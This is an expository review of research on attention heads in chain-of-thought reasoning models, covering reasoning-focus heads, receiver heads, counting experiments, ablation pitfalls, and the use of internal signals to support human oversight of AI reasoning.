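Most studies of attention heads measure only the token that gives the answer. But many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer may already appear in that text, in which case a head can produce it by copying.

Suppose a model is asked how many eggs are left after a cook buys three boxes of four and breaks five. It writes "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7. The answer is 7."

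| Text so far | Next number | Already in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 = | 12 | No |
| 3 × 4 = 12. | 12 | Yes |
| 3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = | 7 | No |
| 3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7. The answer is | 7 | Yes |

A head that copies "7" in the last row has a large effect on the answer, so ablation and patching at that position would both identify it. But the same head would copy an 8 if the subtraction had wrongly given 8. The subtraction happens in the third row, so to find the heads and MLPs behind it, an experimenter has to intervene at the second equals sign instead of at the answer.

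Written steps also let a model do longer calculations. In one pass through the layers, a head in layer 5 can't use anything that layer 30 computes. But when the model writes a result as a token, that token enters at the first layer on the next pass, and heads in every layer can use it.

### Heads that follow the reasoning

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the link between reasoning and answers in three small models, R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-1.5B. DeepSeek made these by distillation, that is, by training them on text from its larger model R1. Each writes its reasoning and then a separate answer that explains the solution. On a set of mathematics problems, the reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The comparison left out responses that ran past the length limit, which probably removed some of the hardest problems.

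The team found the heads involved by adding up each head's attention from the answer to the reasoning. Most of the top ten heads in each model were in the middle layers. As the model writes its answer, the attention of these *reasoning-focus heads* tends to start at the beginning of the reasoning and move forward. It often stops near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model has finished one solution and begins to check it or try another.

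This measure favours long passages. If a question takes up 100 tokens and the reasoning 900, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives 90% of it to the reasoning. One head in the first layer of R1-Llama-8B scored highly for this reason, as its attention was nearly uniform. Zhang and colleagues dealt with the problem by inspecting the attention patterns and left the score uncorrected. *ATTNPO* (2026), which looks for heads that attend more to essential steps than to redundant ones, averages the attention over the tokens in each step, so a long step has no automatic advantage.

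The reasoning-focus heads overlapped little with the models' top induction and retrieval heads, so they probably don't just copy identical tokens. But the answer largely restates the reasoning in order, so heads that copy meaning, like the concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues found, would also attend to the reasoning in order.

In one case, a reasoning-focus head helped to locate an error. R1-Qwen-1.5B had to simplify an expression to 6r² − 4r − 24, but it wrote "C is 0" for the constant term and then dropped the −24. When it wrote "C is 0", the head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ "is just 0, so we can ignore that". The model had apparently confused the cubic term with the constant. However, reasoning-focus heads also attended to the correct value, −24, so attention alone doesn't explain why the model used the wrong value.

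The team also used patching to test whether the answer depends on the reasoning. In a typical pair of prompts, the model has to choose 5 or 6 as the number of sides of a pentagon or a hexagon. The team let the model reason about each prompt and gave both texts the same closing phrases. They then copied the residual stream at the number in the reasoning's conclusion from one run into the other. In the example they show, this moved the logit difference up to about halfway to the other answer. The effect faded in the middle layers, and patching the position just before the answer began to work in about the same layers. The number seems to move from the reasoning to the answer in those layers, which fits the location of the reasoning-focus heads. But the team patched whole vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that those heads move it.

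The patched token was the answer itself, like the first "7" in the egg example, so the experiment shows that the final answer depends on the written conclusion, but not that it depends on the earlier steps. The effect was larger when the conclusion used the same formatting command as the answer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this repetition lets an induction head copy the number.

### Fetching one item at a time

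In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning steps themselves. They had models count records, such as audit scores for cities, scattered through a long text. In texts of 1,000 tokens, the typical model without reasoning always counted correctly when there were 3 records, 30% of the time when there were 10, and never when there were 20. Across twelve comparisons, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

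Without reasoning, certain heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B read from many records at once, just before the answer. With reasoning, the models list the records one by one, and certain heads read mainly from the next record each time. To test how a model keeps its place, the team replaced the internal state at the end of one listed item with the state from the end of the next item. If the fourth item's state replaces the third's, the model should skip the fourth record and list the fifth. Qwen skipped a record this way in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, and the models nearly always continued from the new place. But the inserted states also contain the content of the record, so a model might find its place by looking for whatever follows that record, without keeping a count.

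By the time the models reached the answer, they depended on the list they had written rather than on the original records. Zeroing the internal vectors for the records left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma, while zeroing those for the list lowered it to 1% and 15%. A study that intervened only at the final token would therefore find heads that read the list but miss the heads that had found the records.

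The written list also made the count depend less on content. The team trained classifiers on texts about cities to read the count from the model's internal state at the answer, then tested them on texts about flowers. Without reasoning, the classifiers' accuracy fell by 17 points for Qwen and 15 for Gemma. With reasoning, it fell by 2 points for Qwen and not at all for Gemma. A model may therefore be much less sensitive to content when it writes out the steps than when it answers at once.

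Copying between steps also appears in logic problems. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) describe a head in the last layer of Qwen3-8B that seems to copy each new conclusion, such as "Gary is round", into a written list of known facts. They then changed the attention of selected heads so that a label such as "Rule14" drew on the text of that rule. This improved accuracy on several logic benchmarks.

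### Heads that return to particular sentences

In longer reasoning, some heads repeatedly attend to the same few earlier sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten hard mathematics problems, using one correct and one incorrect response to each, with an average length of 144 sentences. For every head, they measured how much attention each sentence receives from later ones, leaving out close neighbours. They then calculated the kurtosis of these figures, which is high when a few sentences receive far more attention than the rest, and called the heads with the highest kurtosis *receiver heads*. These heads attend mostly to sentences that state a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and much less to calculations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used the same method on a model half the size and also found that many influential sentences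 plan or reflect.

To measure a sentence's importance directly, Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it, and compared the final answers. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed converting the number to decimal first. Far more continuations reached the right answer, 19, with that sentence than without it. Plans and expressions of doubt generally had larger effects than calculations, probably because a plan largely determines the calculations that follow.

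However, the attention a sentence received from receiver heads correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences (0.22 on average). Position also affects how much attention a sentence receives, because later sentences compete with more text but are closer to the sentences that attend to them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidates their results, but their only correction for it was to leave out nearby sentences.

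A sentence can also express doubt after the answer has settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning off after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. They kept only problems where the reasoning helped. The answer usually settled abruptly, often at a single sentence. Gemma-4-26B typically settled after 13–23% of its reasoning and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The remaining reasoning often contained doubts and checks but had little effect on the answer.

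When the team altered 20% of the numbers in the later part, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they altered the earlier part. This may exaggerate the difference, because the model could still read the intact earlier part when the later part was altered. When the team altered the earlier part, they also removed the later part, where the model might have corrected the errors. Cutting reasoning short can also fail to show that a step is important. In the binary problem, it didn't show the importance of the proposal to convert to decimal, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

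### Removing heads during a long response

Ablation is harder to interpret when a model writes many steps, because the experimenter removes the heads at every step and small errors add up. If each step fails independently with probability γ, all *N* steps succeed with probability

(1 − γ)ᴺ

With γ = 2%, that is 82% for 10 steps and 67% for 20. In the counting task, removing random heads from Gemma raised its error rate by only 7 percentage points on the next record, but by 57 points on the final count. Removing the heads that read the next record raised these error rates by 80 and 100 points. Errors on the next record therefore distinguished these heads from random ones more clearly than errors on the final count did.

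R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was less affected. Removing 128 of its 1,920 heads made no significant difference. Removing the top 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%, but removing 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37%. Most of the drop therefore came from removing over a quarter of the heads, regardless of which ones.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They copied head outputs from a run with written steps into a run without them. Copying a single head's output made no meaningful difference, but copying the outputs of a set of heads together moved the model towards the answers it gave with written steps. Removing one such set cut accuracy on 32 word problems from 66% to zero, while removing random heads cut it to 38%. Some responses failed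 because the model left out the phrase that introduces the answer, or confused the problem with a worked example in the prompt. Removing the same heads also cut accuracy on bare sums such as 14 + 312 from 34% to 9%. These heads seem to support several things that a response needs, and reasoning may be only one of them.

### Heads that appear during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared circuits before and after models learned to write out their reasoning. They call a head "emergent" if it joins the circuit after training, since training doesn't add heads to the model itself. When a model learned from written solutions, heads steadily joined the circuit. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, fewer heads joined and many later dropped out. Qwen3-8B, which can switch its reasoning on and off, had no heads that worked only when reasoning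 was on. Switching it off brought many more heads into the circuit.

The team then removed five to ten heads at a time from two distilled R1 models. The table gives the models' scores, in per cent, on two American mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC.

| Heads removed | AIME, 1.5B model | AIME, 7B model | AMC, 1.5B model | AMC, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 40.0 | 66.2 | 81.9 |
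| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 53.3 | 59.0 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 79.5 |

These results give little support to the idea that emergent heads carry out the reasoning. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem. Removing the trivia heads damaged that model far more, and removing any of the three sets raised the larger model's AIME score. Park and colleagues suggest that some emergent heads confuse the model, but with so few problems, chance could account for part of the increase.

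The search may also have picked out heads that control style. It contrasted openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" with others such as "To determine the", and a head could help produce the first kind of opening without helping to solve the problem. The results of circuit searches also vary with the prompts, so some of the turnover among heads during reinforcement learning could be noise.

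A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that written steps affect which heads develop. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers to count letters, one with written lists of the letters it found. The model trained with lists reached 95% accuracy and developed heads that read one letter at a time, while the other reached 21% and developed heads that read from many letters at once.

### Reading a model's reasoning from inside

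Overseeing AI systems involves auditing them before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Written reasoning is convenient evidence for all three, but it doesn't always show when the model reached its answer. Scalena and colleagues trained classifiers to detect that point from the model's internal activity. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. An overseer could use the same classifiers to tell which expressions of doubt came too late to affect the answer.

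Attention heads may help trace where a particular claim came from, as with "C is 0". But Zhang and colleagues already knew the answer was wrong and which sentence contained the error. An overseer without that knowledge would have to search thousands of tokens and hundreds of heads. They would still need an intervention, like the removal of the written list in the counting task, to show which passage the model had used.

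Such methods need written steps. When a model answers without them, researchers have to find the steps inside a single pass, where they may be less distinct. In Qwen3-8B, a classifier identified the running count from the internal state at each written item 98% of the time. When the model answered directly, a classifier working from the records in the text was right only 46% of the time.

Oversight may not require a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had stopped seeking such an account and now judges its methods by measurable tasks connected to safety. He cited work at Anthropic in which simple steering of a model's activations worked better than complex methods. A similar test for attention heads would be whether tracing them reveals errors that a simple classifier or a person reading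 the text would miss.
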